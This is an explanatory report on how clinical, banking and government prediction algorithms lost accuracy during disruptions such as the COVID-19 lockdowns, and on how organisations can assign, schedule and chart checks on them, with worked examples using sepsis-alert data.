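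Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, then built 269 models that relied on very different inputs. Their average precision-recall score fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The researchers also tried to prevent the fall in advance by giving recent cases more weight, training only on the last six months, and rescaling the inputs, but none of these methods worked. The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because both studies tested their models on the same two months of surgery, in which 22 of 2,251 patients died.

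By contrast, a tool at Amsterdam's university hospitals stayed stable. It predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria in a patient's blood, so that doctors can avoid tests that are very unlikely to find any. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, ran it without showing doctors its predictions for 3,035 emergency visits between October 2021 and September 2022. About 11% of the patients had COVID-19, which did not appear in the training data, and the share of patients admitted to hospital fell by more than chance would explain. Yet none of the tool's monthly performance figures crossed a control limit, the value beyond which the researchers would treat a change as more than ordinary variation.

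The evidence on banks is less detailed. In the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), Bholat and colleagues report an August 2020 survey of 26 banks that hold about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of the banks said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The researchers attribute this to changes such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers postpone or reduce payments. The survey does not give the size of the effect. Some banks that reported no harm may also have been surveyed too early to see it in models that predict whether borrowers will repay, because a loan can take many months to go bad.

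### What separated the failures from the survivors

Algorithms differ most clearly in their inputs. Some inputs, such as age or an existing diagnosis, describe the person, while others, such as appointments attended, describe the person's dealings with the organisation. In the VA's records, diagnoses and prescriptions changed little during the pandemic, while visits, admissions and several laboratory and vital-sign measures shifted. The cancer algorithm gave low scores to people who had simply not been tested.

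The Amsterdam tool uses measurements that emergency department staff take from patients whose doctors have already ordered a blood culture. It gives no prediction until it has at least a fifth of the vital signs and a fifth of the laboratory results it needs. With a similar rule, the cancer algorithm might have given some untested patients no score instead of a reassuring one, and a doctor could have noticed that the score was missing. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, a study of lung cancer, offers some further support. It limited a research model to facts known at diagnosis, and the model's risk estimates remained accurate across the COVID years without adjustment.

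Changes in record-keeping can cause the same trouble without a pandemic. *Evaluating Model Performance* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites a hospital database in which models for predicting death suddenly became less accurate around the time of a 2008 switch to a new record system. A disruption that forces staff to use temporary forms or a backup system could have a similar effect.

An algorithm can get worse during a disruption even when its inputs keep their meaning. Age was the most important input in the Munich models, and it means the same in a lockdown as before, but the models still got worse when the mix of operations changed. An expert should therefore also ask who the algorithm is now used on and who it is no longer used on.

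The Amsterdam result calls for some caution because the test began in October 2021, about eighteen months after the first lockdowns. The Munich model had recovered within months, so a test that started this late might have shown it to be stable too. The monthly Amsterdam figures were also noisy because each was based on about 34 positive cultures, so a moderate decline could have stayed within the control limits.

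Whether an algorithm seems to have failed also depends on what people measure. The VA algorithm classified about 90% of veterans correctly in every year, mainly because most veterans are low-risk and it classifies them that way. In Munich, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients who die above those who survive fell only from 0.951 to 0.914, while the precision-recall score halved. The journal version of the cancer study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), likewise found no marked decline in overall ranking. Counting alerts would have revealed the change in the cancer algorithm, which flagged 28% of appointments instead of 35%, but would not have helped at the VA, where the high-risk group is always the top tenth.

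### Ranking four algorithms

Suppose a hospital group enters a lockdown with four algorithms and only enough staff to review one at a time. One orders supplies. Another predicts which patients will miss an appointment, so clinics can double-book those slots. A third chooses which outpatients a nurse should call, and a fourth sorts X-rays so radiologists see the most urgent first.

A simple way to rank them is to estimate how much lasting harm each could add in a week:

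priority = cases × extra error rate × harm per error × share of errors that nobody can put right in time

The extra error rate is the algorithm's exposure to the disruption. Before a review, it can only be an informed guess based on Hollister's questions and any quick trial. Harm is a judgement relative to a small inconvenience. Here, a ward having to borrow supplies counts as 1. All the numbers below are invented.

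| Algorithm | Cases a week | Extra errors per 100 cases | Harm per error | Errors nobody can put right in time | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse calls | 500 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 500 |
| X-ray sorting | 1,000 | 2 | 50 | 40% | 400 |
| Missed appointments | 4,000 | 15 | 2 | 25% | 300 |
| Supplies | 10,000 | 20 | 1 | 10% | 200 |

The nurse-call algorithm should be checked first, even though it handles the fewest cases, because it depends on recent tests and visits, as the cancer algorithm did, and a patient it misses may get worse at home before anyone notices. The supplies algorithm is the most exposed and handles the most cases, but it should be checked last because its mistakes are small and staff can correct nearly all of them.

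Many organisations would score each column from 1 to 5 instead. This is quicker, but multiplying the scores treats a 4 as twice a 2, which the people scoring seldom intend. Adding the scores is worse, because an algorithm unaffected by the disruption can still rank highly if its volume and harm scores are high.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. The New America writers point out that poorer and nonwhite Americans were more likely to pay cash in shops before the pandemic. When they moved online, a fraud detector may have been more likely to flag their purchases. The writers give no figures for this, but the possibility is a good reason to estimate exposure separately for groups whose habits have changed most, and to move an algorithm up the list if one group would bear most of its errors.

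The X-ray algorithm's exposure is the least certain number in the table because the hospital bought the algorithm from a supplier and does not know whether the training images included anything like the new disease. Its input is an image of the patient's body, which suggests that it should stay fairly accurate. The expert's best guess is 2 extra errors per 100 scans, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8.

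If the figure is 0.5, the algorithm's priority is 100 and it drops to last place. If the figure is 8, its priority is 1,600, more than three times that of the nurse-call algorithm. It moves into first place at 2.5, only slightly above the best guess. It therefore matters a great deal whether the figure is nearer 1 or 8, but arguing over whether it is 1.8 or 2.2 would waste time.

The hospital can find out with little effort by having a radiologist take 100 of last week's scans at random and judge how urgent each one was without seeing where the algorithm had put it. The radiologist should find about eight more serious misplacements than usual if the high figure is right, and at most one more if the low figure is right. The sample is probably large enough to decide whether the scan algorithm should get its full review before the nurse-call algorithm, but too small to show how well the scan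 algorithm works.

Disagreement about harm can also change the order. If the clinical director thinks a missed nurse call should score 10 points for harm instead of 20, its priority halves to 250 and it falls to third place. A sample of recent cases can't settle this disagreement, so the people responsible should agree on the harm values before a disruption and record them in the inventory.

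## Assigning the people who check

A radiologist who re-reads 100 scans can discover that the X-ray algorithm has started to misplace urgent cases. She probably cannot find out why, and she may not have the authority to switch it off. Someone else has to trace the cause, and someone has to decide whether to keep using the algorithm. An organisation choosing these people has to consider what each can see and what each stands to gain or lose from the result of the check.

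### Users and subject-matter experts

Front-line users, such as nurses, call workers and fraud investigators, deal with the actual person or payment that an output is about. This probably helped the call workers in Allegheny County recognise wrong scores.

But each user sees only a few outputs. Suppose 40 nurses each handle five alerts a week, and a lockdown raises the share of false alarms from 40% to 60%. The average nurse gets three false alarms a week instead of two, which could easily be chance. Across all 40 nurses, the total rises from 80 to 120, an increase far too large to be chance. The hospital will notice only if someone collects the nurses' reports and counts them. Even a complete count leaves out the patients for whom the algorithm raised no alert.

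Users may also complain about some errors and not others. In joint guidance on managing models, two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), warned that users are less likely to challenge an output that works to their advantage, and that they concentrate on whatever affects their own measured performance or pay. A nurse's pay does not depend on alerts, but a similar bias seems likely, because a false alarm interrupts her work, while a patient the algorithm missed may get worse during someone else's shift.

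The subject-matter expert whom Hollister wanted organisations to question has a wider view of how the disruption has changed the setting. An infectious-disease specialist in April 2020 knew that fever had a new common cause in every ward. But she might not have known that a particular algorithm used temperature, so someone would have had to show her its list of inputs. She would also have been among the busiest people in the hospital. The expert on an algorithm's purpose is often the head of the department that asked for it, who may be slow to admit that it has stopped working.

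### Developers and suppliers

The team that runs a model can see faults that ward staff cannot, such as an empty field or a measurement that now arrives in different units, but it is less able to judge whether a change matters. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 people who build or use model-monitoring tools. One asked how a tool could distinguish a real problem from ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends. Another said they would be "mad" if woken at midnight for a change that turned out not to exist.

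The interviewees wanted an organisation's control of its models not to depend on the person or team that created them. They also wanted monitoring software to leave the decision to retrain to people. Both wishes suit companies that sell central monitoring software, and two of the three researchers worked for one, Fiddler AI. The bank guidance from the OCC, which had nothing to sell, is better support for the first point. It called a model's developer an important source of information who "cannot be relied on as an objective or sole source" for judging the model's quality.

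A supplier can compare customers, so if an alert rate jumps at twenty hospitals in one week, it may see the pattern before any single hospital is sure that something is wrong. This matters because many hospitals buy from the same few companies. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of American hospitals with predictive AI had models from the company that provides their electronic health records. But the supplier will know little about a hospital's temporary wards or cancelled clinics, and it could lose sales by warning customers.

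Customers can have trouble checking a supplier's claims. Illinois's child-welfare department hired a firm to identify children at risk of serious injury or death within two years. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2022) reports that the firm's secret algorithm labelled too many children as high-risk and missed some who were severely harmed. The department eventually stopped using it. The paper attributes some of the problems to secrecy, although a department that follows up its cases can count both kinds of error without seeing any code.

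### Validators, auditors and regulators

Large banks employ validators, people who test models they neither built nor use. The OCC wanted them to have explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and a boss with enough influence to get problems fixed. It considered a record of models the bank had changed because of validators' findings a better sign of independence than a separate place on the organisation chart, which it did not think was enough. It also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, which would reduce the temptation to approve a colleague's model.

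Validators rarely see individual cases, and a bank usually employs only enough of them for its ordinary schedule. Suppose a bank reviews 50 models a year and each review takes one validator four weeks. Five validators can manage this comfortably. If a disruption puts 20 models in doubt at once, the same five people need 16 weeks to review them. Under the 2011 guidance, developers and users may do some of the testing, provided an independent person critically reviews their work and adds further tests. If that takes a validator one week per model, the team finishes in four weeks.

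In banks, internal auditors check whether the bank follows its own procedures for models, and generally do not repeat the validators' tests. An outside auditor can do the same for an organisation that has no auditors of its own. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI. Its standards include monitoring and validating safety performance. Outside auditors have seen many organisations and are not seeking promotion within the one they audit. But that organisation often pays them, and they come by appointment, so they are unlikely to be there in the first week of a lockdown.

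Regulators can ask every organisation in an industry the same question, as the Bank of England did in its survey of banks' models. No single bank could have collected those answers. But the survey came five months after the first lockdown began, which is fast for a regulator but a slow way to check a system such as a fraud detector. A regulator may also have aims besides safety, such as keeping credit flowing or encouraging firms to adopt AI.

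### Appeals from the people affected

Someone whose benefits have stopped may know at once that the agency has the wrong income on file. Validators don't have that knowledge, so an appeal can reveal an error that every internal check has missed. The appellant has an interest in winning, so someone without a stake should decide the appeal, but the facts in it are still useful evidence about the algorithm.

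Appeals are a poor measure of how often an algorithm is wrong because most people never make one, as at YouTube. People also appeal only against errors that hurt them, since a claimant who is paid too much has little reason to write in. A patient whom the cancer algorithm passed over does not know there was anything to appeal.

A sudden rise in appeals is still worth investigating, especially if most of them succeed. But errors can double without any change in the number of appeals if closed offices and busy phone lines keep some people from appealing.

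### Dividing the work in a hospital

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that clinicians report doubts about an AI system and that a governance committee investigate them, and it adds a checklist to this arrangement. Together, the committee's members should understand both the AI system and its clinical use. The committee also monitors the models itself, and it must tell clinicians that it has received their concerns and what it has done about them. Requiring a reply is sensible because people who hear nothing back will probably stop reporting.

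Who checks what depends on what has changed. After an unexpected event such as a new disease, clinicians flag models it may have affected, while the committee monitors performance and maintains a channel for reports. When a hospital replaces its record system, the committee checks beforehand that each model input will still come from the right field, and afterwards looks for statistical changes in inputs and outputs. Clinicians look for models that have started to behave differently for some group of patients.

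*Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) gives the evidence behind the checklist. For example, when American hospitals moved to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes, the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories in insurance claims immediately rose or fell by more than 20%. A doctor could hardly notice this while treating patients, but the IT department knew the date of the change in advance.

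The checklist is vaguer about repairs. It recommends retraining, recalibrating or redesigning models but does not say who should do this. It mentions developers only as partners who help the hospital set up the checklist and the monitoring. Developers are the natural people to correct a model, but the hospital can require an outside supplier to do so only if its contract allows it.

In the letter's main example, a model made by Epic, a health-records company, produced false sepsis alerts in April 2020. The committee at the University of Michigan's hospital, which one of the letter's authors chairs, deactivated the model. This is good evidence that a committee can act during a disruption, but a committee that failed to act would be less likely to publish a letter about it.

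Most American hospitals with predictive AI now have some such body. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, which ran from April to September 2024, hospitals could name more than one group as accountable for evaluating these models:

| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
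| Clinical decision support committee | 56% |
| Designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one accountable group, and over half named at least three. Chang and colleagues compare this with the "three lines of defense" in finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each have a separate job. But the hospitals were not asked how they divide the work. In a hospital with four accountable groups, each may have a separate duty, or each may expect the others to do the checking.

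IT staff come last, although they often learn about changes in record-keeping before anyone else. A hospital that leaves them out of evaluation should at least require them to warn the evaluators about these changes.

Monitoring also appears less complete than the committees would suggest. While 79% of hospitals said they evaluated or monitored models after introducing them, only 58% did so for all or most of their models. At another 18% of hospitals, the person answering, usually the chief information officer, did not know whether anyone was checking. About half of the hospitals responded, and the others may well have weaker arrangements.

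Hospitals seem to pay less attention to models outside direct treatment. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that they were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care. The nurse-call algorithm, ranked first earlier, is a follow-up model. The gap in billing is growing, since the share of hospitals with predictive AI that used it for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, according to Chang and colleagues.

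### What the rules require

American banks received new guidance on who should check their models in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve replaced its 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text. Banks should still arrange "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. But supervisors now judge a validation by its rigour and give little weight to where the validators sit in the organisation.

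Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review every model at least once a year, and more often if necessary. The new guidance sets no interval. How often banks monitor a model should depend on its nature and importance, and they should check whether it still performs as expected when clients, products, data or market conditions change. They should also consider whether several models depend on the same assumption or data. A shared assumption or data source is especially dangerous in a disruption because one change can damage all the models that share it.

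Losing the annual review may matter less in a disruption than it seems, because a bank that had reviewed its fraud detector in February 2020 could have waited until February 2021 and still met the annual minimum. But a yearly obligation gives a bank a reason to employ validators and keep its documents current, and it will need both when conditions change.

The new guidance is also weak. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says supervisors will not criticise a bank for non-compliance "alone". They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

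The guidance also does not cover generative AI, such as chatbots, or agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Federal Reserve leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces that the supervisors will ask for information about how banks use them.

American federal agencies have firmer obligations. The White House Office of Management and Budget set them out in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The strictest apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. National security systems are exempt. Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

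For high-impact AI, an agency must carry out testing and periodic human review where feasible. Its monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the context of use or the data, which would include a lockdown. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Operators need regular training, and people affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. OMB requires most agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

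OMB lets agencies choose how often to review their algorithms. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Officials are most likely to see a review as an impediment in an emergency, when one is most needed. As a safeguard, the officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and reconsider it if conditions change significantly.

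The European Union's AI Act divides oversight duties between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can notice unexpected performance, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. Under Article 72, the supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, partly from its customers.

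The Act's high-risk list includes systems that decide who may receive public benefits or assess people's creditworthiness, but it exempts those that detect financial fraud. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts most systems already in service until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Many existing algorithms could therefore go through another disruption before these duties apply to them.

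Canada's Treasury Board relies more on scheduled checks. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to monitor the outcomes of automated decisions on a schedule that each department sets. Departments must also update a system's impact assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. A lockdown changes neither the functions nor the scope, so it would not trigger an early update. Qualified experts must review a system before launch unless its decisions fall in the lowest of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

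| Rule | Fixed interval | Changed conditions as a reason to check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance of 2011 | At least yearly | Yes | Withdrawn in April 2026 |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | None | Yes | Not enforceable |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | None; agency sets its own | Yes | Binding on federal agencies |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 72 | None; monitoring is continuous | Not named, but poor performance or a risk to people requires action | Law, postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
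| Canadian directive | None; department sets a schedule | Only changes to the system itself | Binding on federal departments |

A private American hospital falls under neither the bank guidance nor the OMB memorandum. An organisation in that position can still borrow the most useful parts: OMB's attention to changed conditions, the old annual minimum, and the European requirement that overseers have the authority to act.

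### Duties for one hospital

Take the X-ray algorithm from the ranking example. It runs day and night, an outside supplier built it, and its fallback is simple. If someone pauses it, radiologists read the scans that doctors have marked as urgent and then the rest in order of arrival. The hospital could assign the duties like this:

| Duty | Who has it | Who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | Any radiologist, radiographer or emergency doctor; IT staff; the supplier | – |
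| Pause the algorithm | The senior radiologist on duty | The supplier and the team that runs the algorithm |
| Investigate | The patient-safety officer, with a radiologist from another site | Anyone who bought or installed the algorithm |
| Review the decision | The chief medical officer | The radiologist who made it |
| Approve a restart | The AI committee | The supplier or the investigators alone |

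Suppose an emergency doctor discovers at two in the morning that the scan of a patient with a collapsed lung is near the bottom of the queue. She rings the senior radiologist, who looks through the queue and finds a second urgent scan in the wrong place. The radiologist applies the criteria the committee wrote in advance and pauses the algorithm. She doesn't need permission, but she must tell the emergency department that scans will now come back in a different order, and record the time and her reasons.

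In the morning, the patient-safety officer takes over. IT staff supply the logs and check whether an input has changed, and the supplier reports whether other customers have the same problem. The radiologist from another site repeats the sample check described earlier. The hospital needs help from the people who run and sell the algorithm, but they should not decide whether it is sound.

The chief medical officer reviews the night's decision by noon. She should also review alarms after which the radiologist left the algorithm running. Otherwise staff will learn that only a pause leads to questions. The radiologist already has a small incentive to leave the algorithm on, because without it she has to manage the queue unaided.

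The power to pause an algorithm should belong to whoever fills a particular post, not to one named expert. If a hospital relies on an expert at home who can be reached nine nights in ten, nobody can pause the algorithm on about 36 nights a year. Adding a deputy who is equally reachable, and whose absences are unrelated to the expert's, reduces this to about four nights. But if a pandemic leaves each of them available only half the time, neither can be reached one night in four, and a blackout that cuts off the phones could make both unreachable at once. The hospital must have a senior radiologist on duty every night anyway, so it can give the power to whoever fills that post.

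A benefits agency would need a different arrangement at night, when its algorithm might process thousands of claims with no caseworker awake to notice a mistake. The agency could let the computer operator on duty hold back any letters that stop a payment if their number exceeds a preset limit, while payments continue. A senior caseworker would examine a sample in the morning and release or cancel the letters. The agency's appeals staff should send the investigators a weekly count of successful appeals and should not report to the manager who runs the algorithm.

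## Deciding how often to check

In the night-time example, the hospital learned about its faulty X-ray algorithm because a doctor went looking for one patient's scan. By then the fault could have been an hour or a month old. To depend less on luck, an organisation can review its algorithms on a schedule, have software monitor them continuously, or agree in advance on triggers (events or measured values that start a review at once). None of the current rules described earlier fixes an interval, so most organisations have to choose their own.

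### Schedules, monitoring and triggers

Suppose a hospital reviews an algorithm every three months and last did so in mid-February. If a lockdown starts in mid-March, the next review is two months away. But a schedule guarantees that someone will eventually look at things no software tracks, such as whether nurses still act on the alerts.

Continuous monitoring is much quicker. Software calculates a few figures every day or week, such as the share of patients an algorithm flags, and warns staff when one changes too much. *CPAS* (Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) describes a thorough version in a system that forecast demand for intensive care in English hospitals. Engineers built the system for the pandemic, but its routine would also suit an existing algorithm. Whenever a day's patient records arrived, the software retrained every model, tested the new versions on cases it had held back,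 and put the results on a dashboard. The aim was to catch gradual changes in the patients and sudden breaks in the data feeds.

Monitoring cannot warn about anything it does not measure. In the bank example, neither the payments nor the alert count revealed that thieves had changed their habits. A scheduled review that followed up a sample of old payments might have found this.

Triggers are useful because a disruption is often obvious from the start. A hospital can decide that a lockdown order, or its first patient with a new disease, will start a review the same day, before any of the figures it monitors have changed. It should write the triggers down in advance, because busy people can always find a reason to postpone a review. But someone has to think of each trigger beforehand, and a hospital that planned for epidemics may have no trigger for a failed phone network.

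Engineers face a similar choice with ageing structures. According to *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021), they inspect at fixed times, or when the estimated risk of failure or a sensor reading passes a threshold. For a single component, these simple rules cost about as much as strategies that required far more elaborate calculations. This is encouraging, but an algorithm can fail on the first morning of a lockdown, whereas steel usually weakens over years. In a disruption, it therefore makes sense to have a trigger start the first review, schedule later reviews at shorter intervals, and monitor the algorithm in between.

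### Which signals arrive first

Suppose an algorithm predicts which patients will enter hospital within 90 days, and a lockdown starts on 16 March. The table lists the signals that could reveal a problem, from fastest to slowest, with approximate times.

| Signal | Example | Earliest useful reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside events | The government announces a lockdown | Before 16 March, or on the day | Shows only that something may go wrong |
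| Inputs | More patients have no recent blood test | Within a day or two | Many changes do no harm |
| Outputs | The algorithm flags fewer patients | Within a week | No use if the algorithm always flags the top tenth |
| User complaints | Nurses say the list looks wrong | Days to weeks | People seldom see the cases it missed |
| Overrides | Nurses reject more of its suggestions | A week or more | Needs enough decisions to count, and staff who record them |
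| Outcomes | More unflagged patients enter hospital | Mid-June | Too late for the first three months |

Complaints come before overrides because a single complaint can reveal a problem on the first day. An override is a person's decision to depart from the algorithm's output in one case, and reviewers can learn little from overrides until they have counted enough to compare with the usual rate.

The date in the last row is a hard limit because a patient scored on 16 March may still enter hospital on 13 June, and nobody can call the prediction wrong before then. Results for the first full month of lockdown are complete only in mid-July. The hospital could instead count patients who enter within 30 days. This would give an earlier warning if the hospital had the same figure for patients before the lockdown, but it would miss any change that affects only admissions after day 30.

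Early signals are also the most ambiguous. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose software warns that younger customers are visiting fewer pages. The shop may be running a campaign aimed at older people, which is harmless. A rival may be holding a sale, in which case the shop should retrain its model. Or someone may have changed the format of a data feed, which needs repairing. The warning looks the same in all three cases, so an engineer needs to know about recent campaigns, market news and software changes to identify the cause.

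Leest and colleagues surveyed 94 studies and found that engineers often invent their own alert rules, such as a warning when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten per cent, and leave the reasons in chat messages or private notes. If the engineer who wrote a rule falls ill during a pandemic, nobody else will know whether it still makes sense. The reasons would be better kept in the inventory. The advice on context is sensible, but the survey mainly shows how researchers and engineers describe their methods and does not measure how many failures the extra information would prevent.

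### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and hospitals try to treat it within hours. Many American hospitals use Epic's sepsis model, the one that Michigan's committee deactivated in April 2020. It scores each patient from 0 to 100. The score is meant to be the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan's hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more, so even a model that worked perfectly would have sent many alerts about patients who never developed sepsis.

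The committee acted three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses were reporting more alerts than they could handle. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked whether alert data supported the nurses' reports. They collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

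The daily number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 in the week that began 21 days before the first case to 6,634 in the week that began 21 days after it. Daily alerts rose by 43% over the same period, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert therefore more than doubled, from 9% to 21%.

Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the healthiest patients were gone. If only patients without alerts had disappeared, the same 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14%. The 410 alerts a day beyond those 953 were additional work for the staff.

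Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the additional alerts were false. Finlayson's letter treats the Michigan case as dataset shift, which may be right, but the remaining patients were also sicker on average, and more of them may have needed attention. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that many hospitals designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit patients with a virus. A review would be justified whether the additional alerts were false or accurate.

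### A control chart for the sepsis alerts

Michigan relied on its nurses. A control chart might have given a warning without them. It is a graph of one figure over time, with limits that show how far the figure normally strays. To draw one, staff take a period when nothing unusual was happening, calculate the average and the standard deviation (a measure of how far the values typically lie from the average), and set limits three standard deviations either side:

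upper control limit = average + 3 × standard deviation

Wong and colleagues' weekly figures are detailed enough to try this. In the eight weeks before the week of the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert ranged from 8.5% to 9.6%. The average was 9.03% and the standard deviation was 0.43 percentage points, so the upper limit is 9.03 + 3 × 0.43, or about 10.3%. The same calculation for daily alerts gives an average of 921 and an upper limit of about 1,047.

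| Week starting | Patients | Alerts a day | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight weeks before | 10,194 | 921 | 9.03% |
| Day 0 (first case) | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | **10.6%** |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | **15.2%** |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | **1,363** | **20.5%** |
| Upper control limit | – | 1,047 | 10.3% |

Figures in bold are above the limit. The share exceeds its limit in the week starting on day 7, and staff could have known this when that week ended, about two weeks after the first case. The number of alerts is just within its limit in the week starting on day 14 and exceeds it the following week. By the end of that week, Michigan had paused its alerts or was about to.

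In the week when the share crossed its limit, there were slightly fewer alerts than usual, at 911 a day, but far fewer patients. Operations had been cancelled, so the model was now scoring a different group of people. The chart gave a useful early warning of this change, but a nurse on the ward would not have noticed any extra work until a week later. A hospital should plot both the share, to track changes in its patients, and the number of alerts, to track the burden on staff.

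The chart looks better here than it would have in one hospital in March 2020, partly because combining 24 hospitals reduces random variation. The average hospital had about 425 patients and 38 alerts a day, and random variation alone would raise its limit to roughly 11%. The 10.6% in the day-7 week would then fall within the limit, and the warning would come a week later, at 15.2%. The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight. They knew when each hospital had its first case and could line up the weeks to match, and it is easier to choose the right figure to plot when the outcome is known.

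The result for the number of alerts also depends on how the hospital estimates the spread. Many charts use the average difference between one week and the next instead of the standard deviation. *Formulas and Tables*, from the charting software company Advantive, recommends multiplying that difference by 2.660 to get the distance from the average to the limit. The average difference here is about 33 alerts, so the limit drops to about 1,009, and the day-14 week now crosses it. The share still crosses its limit in the day-7 week with this method. A hospital should therefore choose its method in advance.

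The starting period also has to be calm, as NCSS's software manual *Individuals and Moving Range Charts* explains. The eight weeks here are only fairly calm, since the share drifted upwards for most of the winter. Letting software recalculate the limits every week with the newest data included would be a worse mistake. After the day-14 week, the limit for the share would then be about 15.4%, and that week's 15.2% would count as normal. In a disruption, staff should keep the old limits until someone decides that the new conditions will last.

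### False alarms across many charts

Limits at three standard deviations are wide to keep false alarms rare. Control charts come from factories, which may have to stop a process to look for the cause of a warning, so false alarms are very expensive, according to lecture notes from Auburn University. For a stable figure that follows a bell curve, *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* puts the chance that any one point falls outside the limits at 0.27%, or about one false alarm in every 370 points.

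A false alarm is rare for one chart but not for a hospital with many. With 100 charts that each gain a point every day, staff would get about one false alarm every four days, or 99 a year. If each takes two hours to investigate, staff would spend five working weeks a year on them. Adding points weekly would reduce false alarms to about 14 a year, but a real problem could go unnoticed for up to six days longer.

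Staff can make a chart more sensitive by adding rules, such as a warning when nine points in a row lie on the same side of the average. *Shewhart ARL*, from the software company SigmaXL, reports a simulation in which a chart with all eight common rules gave a false alarm about every 88 points. At that rate, 100 daily charts would give more than 400 false alarms a year, and staff would probably stop reading them. Real hospital data tend to produce even more false alarms because they rise and fall with weekends and flu seasons. Practitioners in the studies that Leest and colleagues reviewed also complained of too many false alarms when people set thresholds without knowing what is normal for the figure.

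A hospital could instead require two warnings in a row before it starts a full review. This would remove nearly all false alarms caused purely by chance, but in the sepsis data the review would begin after three weeks instead of two. A better compromise might be to have one person look briefly at every first warning, and to start a full review after a second warning or when the first coincides with a complaint or an outside event.

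In a disruption, alarms on different charts will be correlated. If 30 of 100 charts cross their limits on the same day, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and investigating them one at a time would waste a lot of effort. Staff should first look for something the 30 algorithms share, such as a data feed or a group of patients who have stopped coming.

### Small shifts and slow evidence

A chart of this kind tests each point separately, so it is poor at detecting a small change that persists. Suppose a model predicts that 30 of every 100 patients will feel sick after surgery, but from now on 35 do. In one group of 100, an excess of five is close to ordinary variation, because the standard deviation is about 4.6. After ten groups, the excess is 50, more than three times the standard deviation for 1,000 patients, which is about 14.5. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects such changes by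 adding up the differences between the predicted and actual numbers.

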